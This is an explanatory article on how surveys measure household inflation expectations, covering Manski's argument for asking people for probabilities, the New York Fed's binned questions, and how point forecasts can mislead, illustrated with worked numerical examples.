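# Asking for probabilities instead of point forecasts: Manski's argument and the binned questions of consumer expectation surveys

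## Three ways to ask people what they expect

An inflation expectation is a person's belief about how fast prices will rise over a coming period, usually the next twelve months. Economists learn about these beliefs mainly from surveys. For decades they asked respondents either to choose from a few words, such as "up", "down" or "about the same", or to give a single number. From about 1990, the practice of asking for probabilities spread through economics, largely because of the work of Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York adopted this approach in a monthly household survey it launched in 2013, in which respondents divide 100 percent among ranges of possible inflation.

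Economists define inflation as a sustained rise in the overall price level. If the basket of things a typical household buys costs $100 today and $103 a year from now, inflation over that year is 3 percent. Deflation is a fall in the overall price level. If the same basket costs $98 a year from now, deflation is 2 percent, or inflation of minus 2 percent. A jump in the price of gasoline alone isn't inflation, and it counts only as far as it moves the cost of the whole basket. When inflation slows from 5 percent to 3 percent, prices are still rising, so this isn't deflation.

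### Why central banks want to know

Central banks set interest rates with a goal for inflation in mind, which for the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, is 2 percent. Households' expectations matter to central banks because economists think households act on them. *Improving Survey Measures of Household Inflation Expectations* (Bruine de Bruin, Potter and colleagues, 2010) names buying a home, saving and taking out a student loan as decisions that expected inflation can affect. For example, a borrower who expects 4 percent inflation will think the real cost of a loan at 6 percent interest is about 2 percent, because the repayments will be in dollars that buy less each year. A neighbour who expects 1 percent inflation will think the real cost is about 5 percent, and may well decide against the loan.

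Expectations can also affect inflation. Workers who expect prices to rise by 5 percent have reason to bargain for raises of that size, and firms that pay those raises have reason to charge more. For this reason, Potter, Del Negro and two colleagues at the New York Fed call inflation expectations "a crucial determinant of actual inflation" in *The Advantages of Probabilistic Survey Questions* (2017).

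Central bankers also want the answers to find out whether the public believes them. If gasoline prices spike and households still expect about 2 percent inflation over the long run, economists call their expectations anchored. If long-run expectations rise with gasoline prices, the bank has a credibility problem. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues add that people may become less sure about future inflation before they lose faith in the central bank altogether, so growing uncertainty could serve as an early warning. The same researchers acknowledged in 2010 that economists knew relatively little about how much expectations influence what people do.

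Bond markets provide another gauge of expected inflation. Some governments sell both ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and the gap between the two yields partly reflects the inflation that investors expect. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, objects that the gap is easy to interpret only under strong assumptions about investors' attitudes to risk. Even then, it may show only the centre of investors' expectations, not how unsure they are. It also leaves out everyone who doesn't trade bonds, which is most households. Economists use surveys because of these limits.

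### Three surveys

The Michigan Survey of Consumers is the oldest of the three American surveys that matter most here. According to the University of Michigan's *Survey Description*, George Katona founded it in 1946, and its staff now conduct about 1,000 interviews a month. About 50 core questions cover personal finances, business conditions and whether it is a good time to buy large items. Interviewers worked by telephone until 2024, when the survey moved to the web over four months (University of Michigan, *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior*, 2024).

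The *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (SPF) is a quarterly survey of economists who forecast for a living. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. The forecasters give single numbers for many economic variables, and for some of them they also give probabilities.

The third is the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE), which began in June 2013. About 1,200 heads of household answer it online each month, and each stays in the survey for up to a year. It combines features of the other two by asking ordinary households the sort of probability question that the SPF asks professionals.

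### One question in three forms

Ruth, a hypothetical respondent, thinks that inflation over the next twelve months has a 40 percent chance of being 3 percent, a 30 percent chance of being 5 percent, a 20 percent chance of being 9 percent and a 10 percent chance of being 15 percent. Nobody's beliefs are this tidy, but hers make it easy to see what each kind of question collects.

One way is to have people answer in words. In the Michigan inflation question, respondents first say whether they think that "prices in general" will go up, go down or stay where they are over the next 12 months. Ruth answers "go up", as does anyone else who expects prices to rise, whether by 1 percent or 20 percent.

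Much of the Michigan survey works this way. In its questionnaire, *Consumer Sentiment Questionnaire Survey Of Consumers*, respondents say whether there will be more unemployment, less, or about the same, and whether interest rates will go up, go down or stay the same. Other verbal questions are about likelihood rather than direction. Manski's example comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social attitudes, in which people rate their chance of losing their job in the next year as "very likely, fairly likely, not too likely, or not at all likely".

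**As a point forecast.** A point forecast is a single number given as the expected outcome. The Michigan survey asks for one after its verbal question about inflation. Respondents who have said "up" or "down" then say by about what percent they expect prices to move. If Ruth replies "5 percent", the survey records only that number as her view.

The university also asks for a forecast for the next five to ten years, and the direction question then needs an extra step. According to Potter and colleagues, respondents who say "the same" must clarify whether they mean that prices will keep rising at today's rate or that prices will not rise at all, since the phrase can mean either.

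**A binned question** gives the respondent a list of preset ranges, or bins, and asks her to divide 100 percent among them. The SCE has ten bins. Ruth puts 40 percent in the bin for inflation between 2 and 4 percent, 30 in the bin from 4 to 8, 20 in the bin from 8 to 12, and 10 in an open bin, one with no outer limit, for 12 percent or higher. She leaves the other six, which cover lower inflation and deflation, at zero. Her answers now convey much of what she believes, but they lose some detail. For example, she would have put the same 40 percent in the 2-to-4 bin if she had been thinking of 2.5 percent instead of 3.

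A percent-chance question asks for the chance of a single event on a scale from 0 to 100. Ruth would say 60 if asked for the percent chance that inflation will be above 4 percent. A binned question amounts to a set of percent-chance questions, one for each range, whose answers must sum to 100.

Michigan's point forecasts and the SCE's bins each yield a headline number every month, and the two can differ noticeably. For September 2026, the year-ahead figure was 4.6 percent in the University of Michigan's *Surveys of Consumers* (2026) and 3.9 percent in the SCE, the SCE's highest since May 2023, according to Reuters' *NY Fed September survey finds public expecting more near-term inflation* (2026). Format is not the only possible reason for the gap. The two surveys reach different people, and Michigan's respondents forecast "prices in general" while the SCE's forecast "inflation". The New York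 Fed also calculates its headline from the binned answers, while Michigan uses the single numbers. The figures can also change quickly. Santos (2026), in *US Inflation Fear Eases to 3.7% in November*, reported that Michigan's figure had fallen from 4.7 to 3.7 percent in a month.

### Describing what one person believes

Ruth's list is her subjective probability distribution, which is the set of chances a person gives to each possible outcome, adding up to 100 percent. Potter and colleagues explain that it is subjective because the definition requires only that the chances obey the laws of probability and that the person revise them by consistent rules when news arrives. The chances needn't match anyone else's, or the true ones.

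The mode, median and mean each locate the centre of such a distribution, and the standard deviation and interquartile range measure its spread.

| Statistic | What it is | For Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The outcome with the highest chance | 3 percent |
| Median | The middle outcome: counting up from the lowest, the one at which the chances first reach 50 percent | 5 percent |
| Mean | The average outcome, with each outcome weighted by its chance | 6 percent |
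| Standard deviation | The typical distance of outcomes from the mean | About 3.7 percentage points |
| Interquartile range | The width of the middle half, from the 25 percent mark to the 75 percent mark | 6 percentage points, from 3 to 9 |

The mean comes from multiplying each outcome by its chance and adding up:

0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.

For the standard deviation, take each outcome's distance from that mean, square it, weight the squares by the same chances, add them, and take the square root:

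√(0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 81) = √13.8 ≈ 3.7.

More than half of the 13.8 comes from the outcome of 15 percent, to which Ruth gives only one chance in ten, because squaring gives more weight to distant outcomes. If she changed her worst case from 15 percent to 25, her mean would rise to 7 and her standard deviation to about 6.4, but her median and interquartile range would not change.

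The same statistics can describe a group of people as well as one person's beliefs. If five respondents give point forecasts of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 percent, the median is 3 but the mean is 6, because of the one respondent who answered 18. Household surveys collect many answers that high. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues note that from May to July 2008, a quarter of Michigan respondents expected prices to rise by 10 percent or more within a year. The New York Fed does not delete or cap extreme answers, so it reports medians across respondents for most of its questions. It reports means for questions whose scale limits the answers, such as the percent chance, from 0 to 100, of losing one's job.

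### Uncertainty and disagreement

Here, uncertainty means the spread of one person's distribution, and disagreement means the spread of expectations across people. The two are easy to confuse because the same statistics can measure both.

A hypothetical example of two towns shows how uncertainty differs from disagreement. In the first town, every resident thinks inflation next year will be either 2 percent or 8 percent, with a 50 percent chance of each. Each resident is uncertain, with an interquartile range of 6 points, but they all agree with one another. If they report their means as point forecasts, they all say 5 percent. In the second town, half the residents are certain of 2 percent and the other half are certain of 8 percent. Nobody is uncertain, but they disagree, and the interquartile range across residents is 6 points.

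Averaging the probabilities over all the residents of each town gives the same result for both towns, a 50 percent chance on 2 and a 50 percent chance on 8. A chart of average answers to a binned question would therefore look the same for both towns, so a researcher who wants to separate uncertainty from disagreement has to keep each person's answers together.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues did this in an experimental survey that the New York Fed ran before the SCE. Starting in November 2007, they surveyed the same people roughly every six weeks and collected both point forecasts and binned answers. They measured disagreement as the interquartile range of the point forecasts across respondents. To measure uncertainty, they calculated an interquartile range from each respondent's binned answers and took the median of those ranges.

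Respondents' uncertainty about inflation fell considerably after the middle of 2008, while disagreement among them rose sharply during much of the survey's two years. Economists have often used disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty because they only had point forecasts. Anyone who did so with this survey could have concluded that people were becoming less sure about inflation while the typical respondent was becoming more sure.

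## Manski's case for asking for probabilities

For decades, economists largely chose not to collect data on people's uncertainty. They taught their students to trust what people do and discount what they say. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argued that this rule fails when people choose under uncertainty, because their choices then depend on both what they want and what they believe. He concluded that economists should ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities. He repeated the argument for macroeconomists in 2017.

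### Why choices are not enough

In the standard economic model, a person choosing under uncertainty gives every possible outcome a probability, which represents her beliefs, and a value, which represents her preferences. She then picks the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. An economist who watches her choose would like to work out her beliefs and preferences so that he can predict what she will do when something changes.

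Suppose that two homeowners, Omar and Lena, can each pay $100 for a barrier that would prevent $1,000 of flood damage. Omar thinks the chance of a flood is 5 percent, but he hates losses and counts every dollar of loss as $2.50. Lena thinks the chance is 15 percent and counts a dollar as a dollar. To find what the barrier is worth to each of them, multiply the chance of a flood by the damage and by the weight on losses:

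Omar: 0.05 × 1,000 × 2.5 = $125

Lena: 0.15 × 1,000 × 1 = $150

Both buy the barrier, so an economist who sees only the purchases can't tell the buyers apart. But they respond differently when conditions change. If the price rises to $140, only Lena still buys. If the price stays at $100 and the city convinces everyone that the true risk is 5 percent, the barrier is worth only $50 to Lena, so she stops buying, while Omar still buys.

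Watching Omar choose at many different prices would help only a little. The economist could learn that the barrier is worth $125 to him, but a 5 percent chance with a weight of 2.5 gives that value, and so does a 12.5 percent chance with a weight of 1. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind will not show which one is right. If Omar also reports a 5 percent chance, the economist can work out that his weight on losses is 2.5.

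Manski's own illustration is the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money with a second player. If the second player accepts, both get their shares, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer an even split, and experimental economists took this as a sign that many people care about fairness. Manski showed that selfish proposers may make the same offer because they fear a refusal. He worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs. With $10 to divide, the offers are:

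| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent for an offer of nothing, rising to 100 percent at $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising to 100 percent at $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising to 100 percent only at $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

The selfish proposer in the bottom row thinks that each extra dollar offered adds 10 percentage points to the chance of acceptance. If he offers $5, he has a 50 percent chance of keeping $5, worth $2.50 on average. If he offers $4, he has a 40 percent chance of keeping $6, worth only $2.40 on average. Four of the six kinds of proposer offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish.

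### The assumption that people are right

Economists have usually dealt with this problem by assuming what people believe. Their standard assumption is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, given what they know. This leaves only preferences to estimate, but the estimates can be wrong. If the true flood risk is 5 percent, an economist who assumes rational expectations will infer Omar's preferences correctly. But he will wrongly conclude that Lena, who would pay up to $150, weighs each dollar of loss as if it were three.

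Manski thinks the assumption is usually implausible because ordinary people, like economists, have to learn about the world from limited evidence. His main example is the decision to go to college. A teenager who wants to know how much a degree would raise her earnings faces the question that labour economists study as the "returns to schooling". Economists still disagree about the answer despite having large datasets, and she has only a few relatives and friends to go by. Neither she nor the economists can observe what her cousin with a degree would have earned without one. Manski sees no reason to think that teenagers have solved a problem that experts are still working on.

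An economist who assumes rational expectations must still decide what people know before assigning them beliefs. Economists studying schooling have made different assumptions about this. Freeman assumed in 1971 that students look at the average income of earlier students in the same field and ignore their own ability. Willis and Rosen assumed in 1979 that students take their ability into account and know how it affects their earnings. Manski and Wise assumed in 1983 that students judge a college by comparing their own test score with the average score there.

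A researcher who guesses wrong about what students know can misjudge what they care about. Suppose college pays off much more for able students, but students have no idea how able they are. Able and less able students will then enrol at similar rates. A researcher who assumes students know their ability will see some students passing up large gains and others enrolling for small ones, and may conclude that young people don't care about money. Manski derived this result from a simple model of schooling in 1993.

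The best-known defence of the assumption is a comparison with pool, which Manski traces to a 1948 article by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage. An expert pool player can predict where a ball will go without knowing physics, so perhaps people can form accurate expectations without doing statistics. Manski replies that a pool player practises the same shots on the same kind of table for years and sees each result at once. Most people, by contrast, choose a college only once. His reply allows for rational expectations where people do get practice. A baker predicting how many loaves she will sell tomorrow, for example, is in a fairly similar position to the pool player.

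Survey answers are also evidence against the assumption of rational expectations. When almost nobody has inside information about a question, people with rational expectations should give roughly the same probabilities. Manski and his colleague Jeff Dominitz put such a question on the Michigan survey, asking for the percent chance that $1,000 invested in a diversified stock fund would be worth more a year later. The average answer among 3,257 people was 42 percent, with a standard deviation of almost 29 percentage points. Men averaged 45 percent and women 39 percent.

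A good part of these differences seems to reflect real disagreement, although a defender of rational expectations could attribute them all to careless answering. Manski tested this with respondents whom the survey interviewed again six months later. When two people's first answers differed by 10 points, their second answers differed by 4.3 points on average. If carelessness were the only cause, the average difference in the second answers would have been zero. The answers were still far from stable.

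Another defence comes from the macroeconomist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that forecasts based on past behaviour may fail because a new policy can change people's expectations and so their behaviour. He thought economists could predict people's responses only by assuming that people and economists shared a view of the economy. Manski accepts the warning but says that neither Lucas nor any other macroeconomist has shown that rational expectations are necessary for prediction. Still, part of Lucas's problem remains even with good survey data. The city could know that Lena sees a 15 percent risk today without knowing how far she would trust its new figure. To learn that, economists need to study how people revise their beliefs, and Manski ends both articles by calling for such research.

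### The trouble with words

Sociologists and social psychologists asked people about their expectations long before economists did, but they mostly asked for answers in words. Manski has two complaints about these questions.

First, people use the same words for different chances. In the General Social Survey's question about losing one's job, one worker may call a 10 percent chance "fairly likely" while another uses the phrase only for a 50 percent chance. Psychologists have found since the 1960s that people differ widely in the numbers they attach to such phrases. The same person may also use a word differently for different events, calling a 10 percent chance of losing a job likely but not a 10 percent chance of rain.

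The other complaint is that a few words can't convey much. Interviewers for the Current Population Survey, a large US Census Bureau household survey, asked women whether they expected to have any more children, and the women could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". A woman who sees a 20 percent chance and one who sees an 80 percent chance might both say "uncertain".

Election polls have the same weakness. In February 2000, Gallup's interviewers asked people whether they would be more likely to vote for Al Gore or George W. Bush. Suppose that 60 percent say Gore, that everyone votes and that there are no other candidates. Those who named Gore have at least a 50 percent chance of voting for him, and those who named Bush have at most a 50 percent chance of doing so. Gore's expected share of the vote could then be as low as

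0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 percent

or as high as

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 percent.

These are extreme cases, and a pollster could narrow the range a good deal by using results from past elections, but the answers alone are consistent with anything from a heavy defeat to a landslide.

Manski tried both kinds of question on 50 people in Evanston, Illinois, shortly before that election. Of the 36 who said they would "definitely" vote, most gave a chance of 99 or 100 percent, but one gave 85 percent and another 80. The ten who said "probably" varied much more, with one giving 40 percent, one 78, and six 100. Those six gave higher chances than some who had said "definitely". Fifty people in one town are too few to show how common this is, but their answers show that ranking people by their words can give a different order from ranking them by their numbers.

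### What numbers make possible

A probability has the same definition for everyone. Twenty percent means 20 chances in 100, whether the event is rain or unemployment, so researchers have some reason to compare one person's answer with another's. But the answers may not be comparable, because a person may say "50 percent" when she only means that she doesn't know.

Researchers can also do arithmetic with probabilities. In a national telephone survey that Manski and Dominitz ran from 1994 to 2002, workers gave the percent chance that they would lose their job within a year and the percent chance that, if they did, they would find another at least as good. If a worker answers 20 percent and 60 percent, her chance of losing her job and not finding another at least as good is 20 percent of 40 percent, or 8 percent.

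This calculation showed that the combined risk hardly varied with age. Older workers thought they were much less likely to lose their jobs than younger workers did, but they were also less hopeful about finding a good replacement, and the two differences cancelled out. Researchers could not have calculated the combined risk from the General Social Survey's verbal answers, such as "not too likely" and "somewhat easy".

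Researchers can also check the answers against the rules of probability. If a person sees a 30 percent chance that her income will be below $40,000, she can't consistently see only a 20 percent chance that it will be below $50,000. Manski and Dominitz had interviewers point out such contradictions during the call. Finally, researchers can compare stated probabilities with how often the events occur. Psychologists have done so since 1906, at first mainly with experts such as weather forecasters.

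### Juster's car buyers

Manski credits the economist Juster (1966) with the idea of using probabilities in this way. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, Juster set out to explain why surveys of buying plans forecast sales of cars and appliances poorly. In these surveys, households said whether they planned or expected to buy a car in the next six or twelve months, and analysts used the share who said yes to predict sales.

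The difficulty was that most cars went to people who had said no. Juster wrote the share of all households that buy as

x = pr + (1 − p)s

where p is the share of households that intend to buy, r is the share of those households that do buy, and s is the share of the other households that buy anyway. Suppose that 10 percent of households intend to buy and half of them do, while 10 percent of the rest also buy. Sales then come to 5 + 9 = 14 percent of households, and most of the buyers are people who had no plan to buy. If the last figure rises from 10 to 13 percent, total sales go up by almost a fifth. The survey gives no hint of it, because the share of intended buyers is still 10 percent.

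Juster's explanation was that people say they intend to buy a car when their chance of buying one is high enough to make "yes" a more accurate answer than "no". Everyone with a lower chance says no, whether that chance is 2 percent or 40 percent. He reasoned that it would be better to ask for the chance itself.

Juster tested the idea with the US Census Bureau. In a 1963 pilot in a Detroit suburb, respondents chose from a card with eleven answers, from "absolutely no chance" to "absolutely certain". Only the middle answer had a number attached, "50-50", and suspiciously many people chose it. For the main experiment, Juster attached odds to every answer, such as "slight possibility (2 in 10)" and "probable (7 in 10)", and the answers no longer clustered in the middle.

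The main experiment began in July 1964 with about 800 households that had just taken part in the Census Bureau's regular survey of buying plans. Interviewers went back with the new card, in most cases within days. They returned in January 1965 to find out what the households had bought.

The new question worked best on people who had all given the same answer to the old one. About a tenth of the sample had answered "don't know" when asked about their buying plans, and all of them gave a probability. Among 300 households with no plan to buy a car, 32 bought one. Juster split these households by their answers on the card, which covered the next 6, 12 and 24 months. Of the 180 that had reported no chance of buying in any of these periods, 8 (about 4 percent) bought a car, compared with 24 (20 percent) of the 120 that had reported some chance.

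The probabilities accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in car buying between households, compared with 9 percent for the stated plans. Even perfectly accurate probabilities would leave much of the variation unexplained, because a household either buys a car or doesn't. Once Juster had taken the probabilities into account, the stated plans added no useful information about who would buy.

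For appliances, the probabilities again predicted purchases better than the plans did, but by less, and the plans still added some information. Among households that planned to buy a car, the six-month probabilities were hardly related to who bought one, perhaps because strikes that autumn had left new cars in short supply. The probabilities were also too low on average. Households gave an average 12 percent chance of buying a car within six months, but 17 percent bought one, even with the shortage. Juster's card therefore separated likely buyers from unlikely ones better than it predicted how many cars people would buy.

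Some market researchers took up the idea, but economists did little with it for about 25 years.

### Objections

Economists ignored Juster's result mainly because they had already decided that what people say is poor evidence. Manski looked for the research behind this view and found little. In 1946 the economist Fritz Machlup had criticised attempts to interview businessmen about their costs and revenues. In the 1950s and early 1960s, several studies, including one by Juster, found that people's verbal answers about their finances predicted their purchases poorly. Economists concluded that all data on expectations were suspect, although the studies had tested only verbal questions.

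Sceptics also point out that survey respondents have no reason to answer carefully or honestly. In a laboratory, a researcher can give them one by paying them less the further their stated probability is from what happens. Suppose that a person believes the chance of an event is p and states q, and that the researcher deducts the squared distance between q and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The deduction she should expect is

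p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q equals p. If she believes the chance is 30 percent, she expects to lose 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by saying 50 percent. Household surveys seldom use this method because someone would have to check whether each event took place. It also assumes that people care only about their average payment. Manski's answer is that other survey questions lack such incentives too, and that he knows of no evidence that questions about expectations suffer more from it.

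People answered questions asking for probabilities about as often as they answered verbal ones, and they used the whole scale, though they usually rounded. Other researchers were therefore largely wrong when they told Manski, as he began collecting probabilities in the early 1990s, that people would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100 percent.

Some psychologists have objected that people don't think in numbers. Zimmer argued in the 1980s that people reason about uncertainty in words, so researchers should ask for words. Wallsten and colleagues found in 1993 that most people prefer to express their own beliefs in words but to receive other people's beliefs as numbers. Almost all were willing to give numbers when the situation called for it. Manski thinks this is enough, because a survey only needs people to be able and willing to give numbers, even if they prefer words.

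That reply is only partly convincing. People will also answer in words or give a single number if asked, so their willingness to give a probability doesn't show that they had one in mind. Manski admits this and suggests that some people may have only a range in mind, such as 30 to 70 percent, which surveys could let them report.

A related objection is that people are bad at judging probabilities. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described experiments in which people relied on rules of thumb when they should have used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Another psychologist, Gerd Gigerenzer, replied that people do much better when they see the evidence as counts, such as "30 out of 10,000 cases", instead of percentages. Manski doesn't need to take a side, because if people's beliefs are often wrong, economists can't infer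 those beliefs by assuming that people are right, and so have all the more reason to measure them. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought that people bet on a team because they believe it will win, which treats beliefs as something people have before they choose.

A harder problem for Manski is that people may mix up how likely an event is with how bad it would be. His argument depends on separating beliefs from preferences. If Omar says 12.5 percent instead of 5 because he dreads a flood, his answer already includes his dislike of losses, and the economist still can't separate the two. The finance economist John Cochrane suggested in 2011 that people may answer questions about investments in roughly this way. As of 2017, Manski knew of no study that had tested the suggestion.

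Some answers do look like this. In a 1997 survey, American 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20 percent on average, when the actual death rate was about 0.4 percent. Adults have greatly overstated their risk of burglary. But the same adults were about right, on average, about their chances of losing their job, which people surely dread too. Manski doubts that the mixing is general, though he has no firm explanation for the overstated risks of death and burglary.

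## What a point forecast leaves out

A point forecast is less vague than an answer in words, but a respondent who has a range of outcomes in mind must reduce that range to one figure without instructions for doing so. An economist who sees only the figure can't tell which feature of her beliefs it represents or how sure she is.

### Several honest answers

Carmen, another hypothetical respondent, sees a 20 percent chance that inflation over the next year will be between 0 and 2 percent, a 45 percent chance of 2 to 4, a 25 percent chance of 4 to 8, and a 10 percent chance of 8 to 12.

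She could report her mean. Her percentages don't show where in each range she expects inflation to land, so the simplest method is to put all of a bin's probability at its midpoint:

0.20 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.10 × 10 = 4.05.

She could also report her median. She puts a 20 percent chance on values below 2 percent and a 45 percent chance on the next bin, 2 to 4 percent, so she needs 30 of those 45 points to reach 50. If her probability is spread evenly across that bin, the median is two-thirds of the way from 2 to 4, or about 3.3 percent. Or she could report her mode, which is probably near 3 percent, the middle of the bin where her probability is densest. She could answer 4, 3.3 or 3 percent with equal honesty.

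Manski points out that people who survey professional forecasters usually ask them just to "predict" or "forecast" an outcome, without mentioning means, medians or modes. The SCE includes a point-forecast question alongside its binned one, worded in terms of the rate respondents "expect" and their "best guess". A statistician might read "expect" as a request for the mean, but the finance economist Cochrane wrote in 2011 that anyone who teaches business students soon learns that the everyday meaning is quite different.

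The best figure for Carmen depends on how her loss from a wrong guess grows with the error. If it grows with the square of the error, so that large misses are especially bad, she should give her mean. If it grows in proportion to the error, she should give her median. A guess slightly above the median would be closer to half of the possible outcomes and further from the other half, so it would not reduce her expected loss.

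Errors in one direction may also cost more than errors in the other. Suppose Carmen is planning a household budget, and guessing a percentage point too low costs her three times as much as guessing a percentage point too high. She should then raise her guess to 5.6 percent, so that only a quarter of her probability lies above it.

People with the same beliefs can therefore give different point forecasts, and people with different beliefs can give the same one. Carmen's neighbour Tom is certain that inflation will be between 2 and 4 percent. He says 3 percent, and so does Carmen if she reports her mode. Suppose an employer offers each of them a 4 percent raise for the coming year. Tom is sure that his pay will keep up with prices. Carmen sees a 35 percent chance that hers will fall behind, which gives her a reason to bargain for more, but her point forecast doesn't show this.

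Asking the same person again later doesn't solve the problem. If news about oil leads Carmen to move 10 percentage points of probability from the 2-to-4 bin to the 8-to-12 bin, her mean rises from 4.05 to 4.75 and her median from about 3.3 to 3.7, but her mode stays near 3. A survey could record a rise of 0.7 points, a rise of about 0.4 or no change, depending on which of the three she reports.

### Checking the number against the bins

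When people give both a point forecast and probabilities, researchers can check whether the two are consistent. Engelberg, Manski and Williams did this in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (2009), using the SPF's forecasts of inflation and of growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces.

Carmen's mean of 4.05 depends on the assumption that her probability sits at the midpoints. Fitting a smooth curve to her answers would only replace that assumption with another. The check that Engelberg and his co-authors devised avoids such assumptions by asking how low and how high the mean could possibly be. The mean is lowest if all the probability in each bin sits at the bin's lower limit, and highest if it all sits at the upper limit. For Carmen, each bin adds the following amounts to the mean:

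| Bin | Chance | All at the lower limit | All at the midpoint | All at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 percent | 20 percent | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 to 4 percent | 45 percent | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| 4 to 8 percent | 25 percent | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 to 12 percent | 10 percent | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Mean | | 2.70 | 4.05 | 5.40 |

Her mean must therefore lie between 2.7 and 5.4 percent. She puts a 20 percent probability on values below 2 percent and a 65 percent probability on values below 4 percent, so her median must lie between 2 and 4 percent. Her mode, the single most likely value, could be in any bin, because the probability within a bin could be concentrated in a narrow spike.

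A point forecast of 3 or 4 percent is consistent with both ranges. A forecast of 5 percent fits only the range for Carmen's mean, and 2.5 percent fits only the range for her median. Her budget figure of 5.6 percent is outside both, although she had a sensible reason for choosing it. A forecast outside both ranges can't be the mean or the median of the distribution that the person reported, but it isn't necessarily careless.

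Open-ended bins weaken the check on the mean. If Carmen moved the highest 10 percent of her probability into a bin for "12 percent or higher", her mean would have no upper limit unless a researcher assumed one, though her median would still lie between 2 and 4 percent.

Most of the professionals' point forecasts were close to the centre of their own distributions. When the two differed, the point forecasts tended to be more favourable, with faster GDP growth or lower inflation. The researchers found this tendency whether they measured the centre by the mean, the median or the mode, so it is hard to explain simply as forecasters choosing to report one of these measures over another.

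The gap could arise because forecasters mind some errors more than others, a possibility Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann raised for macroeconomic forecasts in 2008. It could also arise if forecasters update their point forecasts every quarter but revise their probabilities less often. After good news, their point forecasts would then be more favourable than their probabilities imply. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

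Engelberg and colleagues concluded that organisations should stop asking forecasters for point predictions and instead collect probabilities and calculate the centre and spread from them. This is a strong recommendation, given that most of the point forecasts were close to the centre. The better argument for it is that the exceptions tended to deviate in the same direction, so averaging wouldn't cancel them out.

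Households' point forecasts are less consistent with the probabilities they give. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, applied the same check to 1,283 people who answered the SCE in December 2021. Only 58 percent of the point forecasts fell within the range that the person's probabilities implied for the mean, and 62 percent within the range for the median. That month they also put the SCE's questions to 101 Americans recruited online, and the shares were similar, at 62 and 63 percent.

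These shares depend partly on the width of the bins, since a point forecast is more likely to fall within a wider range. Other groups in the experiment saw different bins. When the researchers made every closed bin a quarter as wide, only 39 percent of the point forecasts were consistent with the mean. When they merged the middle bins into a single range from 0 to 8 percent, 78 percent were. So although about two in five SCE respondents failed the check on the mean, that doesn't show that two in five households have muddled beliefs.

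A mismatch also does not show which of the two answers is wrong. In the same experiment, moving the whole set of bins up or down changed people's probabilities but left their point forecasts about where they were, so at least some of the mismatches may come from the binned answers, even though those contain more detail.

### When everyone says 3 percent

Economists who use disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty assume that people whose point forecasts are close together feel sure of them.

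Twenty forecasters could all predict 3 percent inflation when each sees a 50 percent chance of 3 percent, a 25 percent chance of 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of 5 percent. The mean, median and mode of this distribution are all 3 percent, so the forecast is the same whichever one they report. Its standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points.

Then a war breaks out near a major oil producer. All twenty forecasters keep a 50 percent probability on 3 percent but move the rest to −3 and 9 percent, because they think the war could bring either a deep recession or a surge in prices. Each forecaster's standard deviation triples to about 4.2 points. All twenty still predict 3 percent, so the spread of their point forecasts is still zero.

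An economist who had their probabilities could combine all twenty distributions into one and split its variance, the square of the standard deviation, into two parts:

variance of the combined distribution = average variance within each person's distribution + variance of the means across people.

The first part measures uncertainty and the second measures disagreement. The panel's uncertainty is 2 before the war and 18 afterwards, while its disagreement is 0 both times. Point forecasts can at best show the disagreement.

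The economists Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros made this objection forcefully in 1987. Manski calls it "illogical" to measure uncertainty by the differences between forecasters, even if they all choose their point forecasts in the same way. He lists twelve studies that did so, seven of them published after Zarnowitz and Lambros's article. The method could still be useful if uncertainty and disagreement usually rise and fall together, but researchers can test this only by collecting probabilities. In the New York Fed's experimental survey, the two moved in opposite directions for much of the time.

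The spread of point forecasts doesn't even measure disagreement reliably. If four people share Carmen's beliefs but report the mode, the median, the mean and the budget figure respectively, their forecasts will range from 3 to 5.6 percent.

Central banks' own forecasts can be misread in similar ways. When Manski compared two central banks in 2017, the Bank of England published fan charts showing how likely its Monetary Policy Committee considered different outcomes, while the Federal Reserve published the range of its policymakers' individual point forecasts. If both had shown inflation between 1 and 3 percent, the British range would have meant that the committee as a whole saw no chance of inflation outside it. The American range would have meant only that no policymaker had named a figure outside it, and every one of them might have thought 5 percent quite possible. The fan charts, however,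 left out any disagreement within the committee. Manski suggested that both banks collect and publish probabilities from each policymaker.

### Following forecasters one at a time

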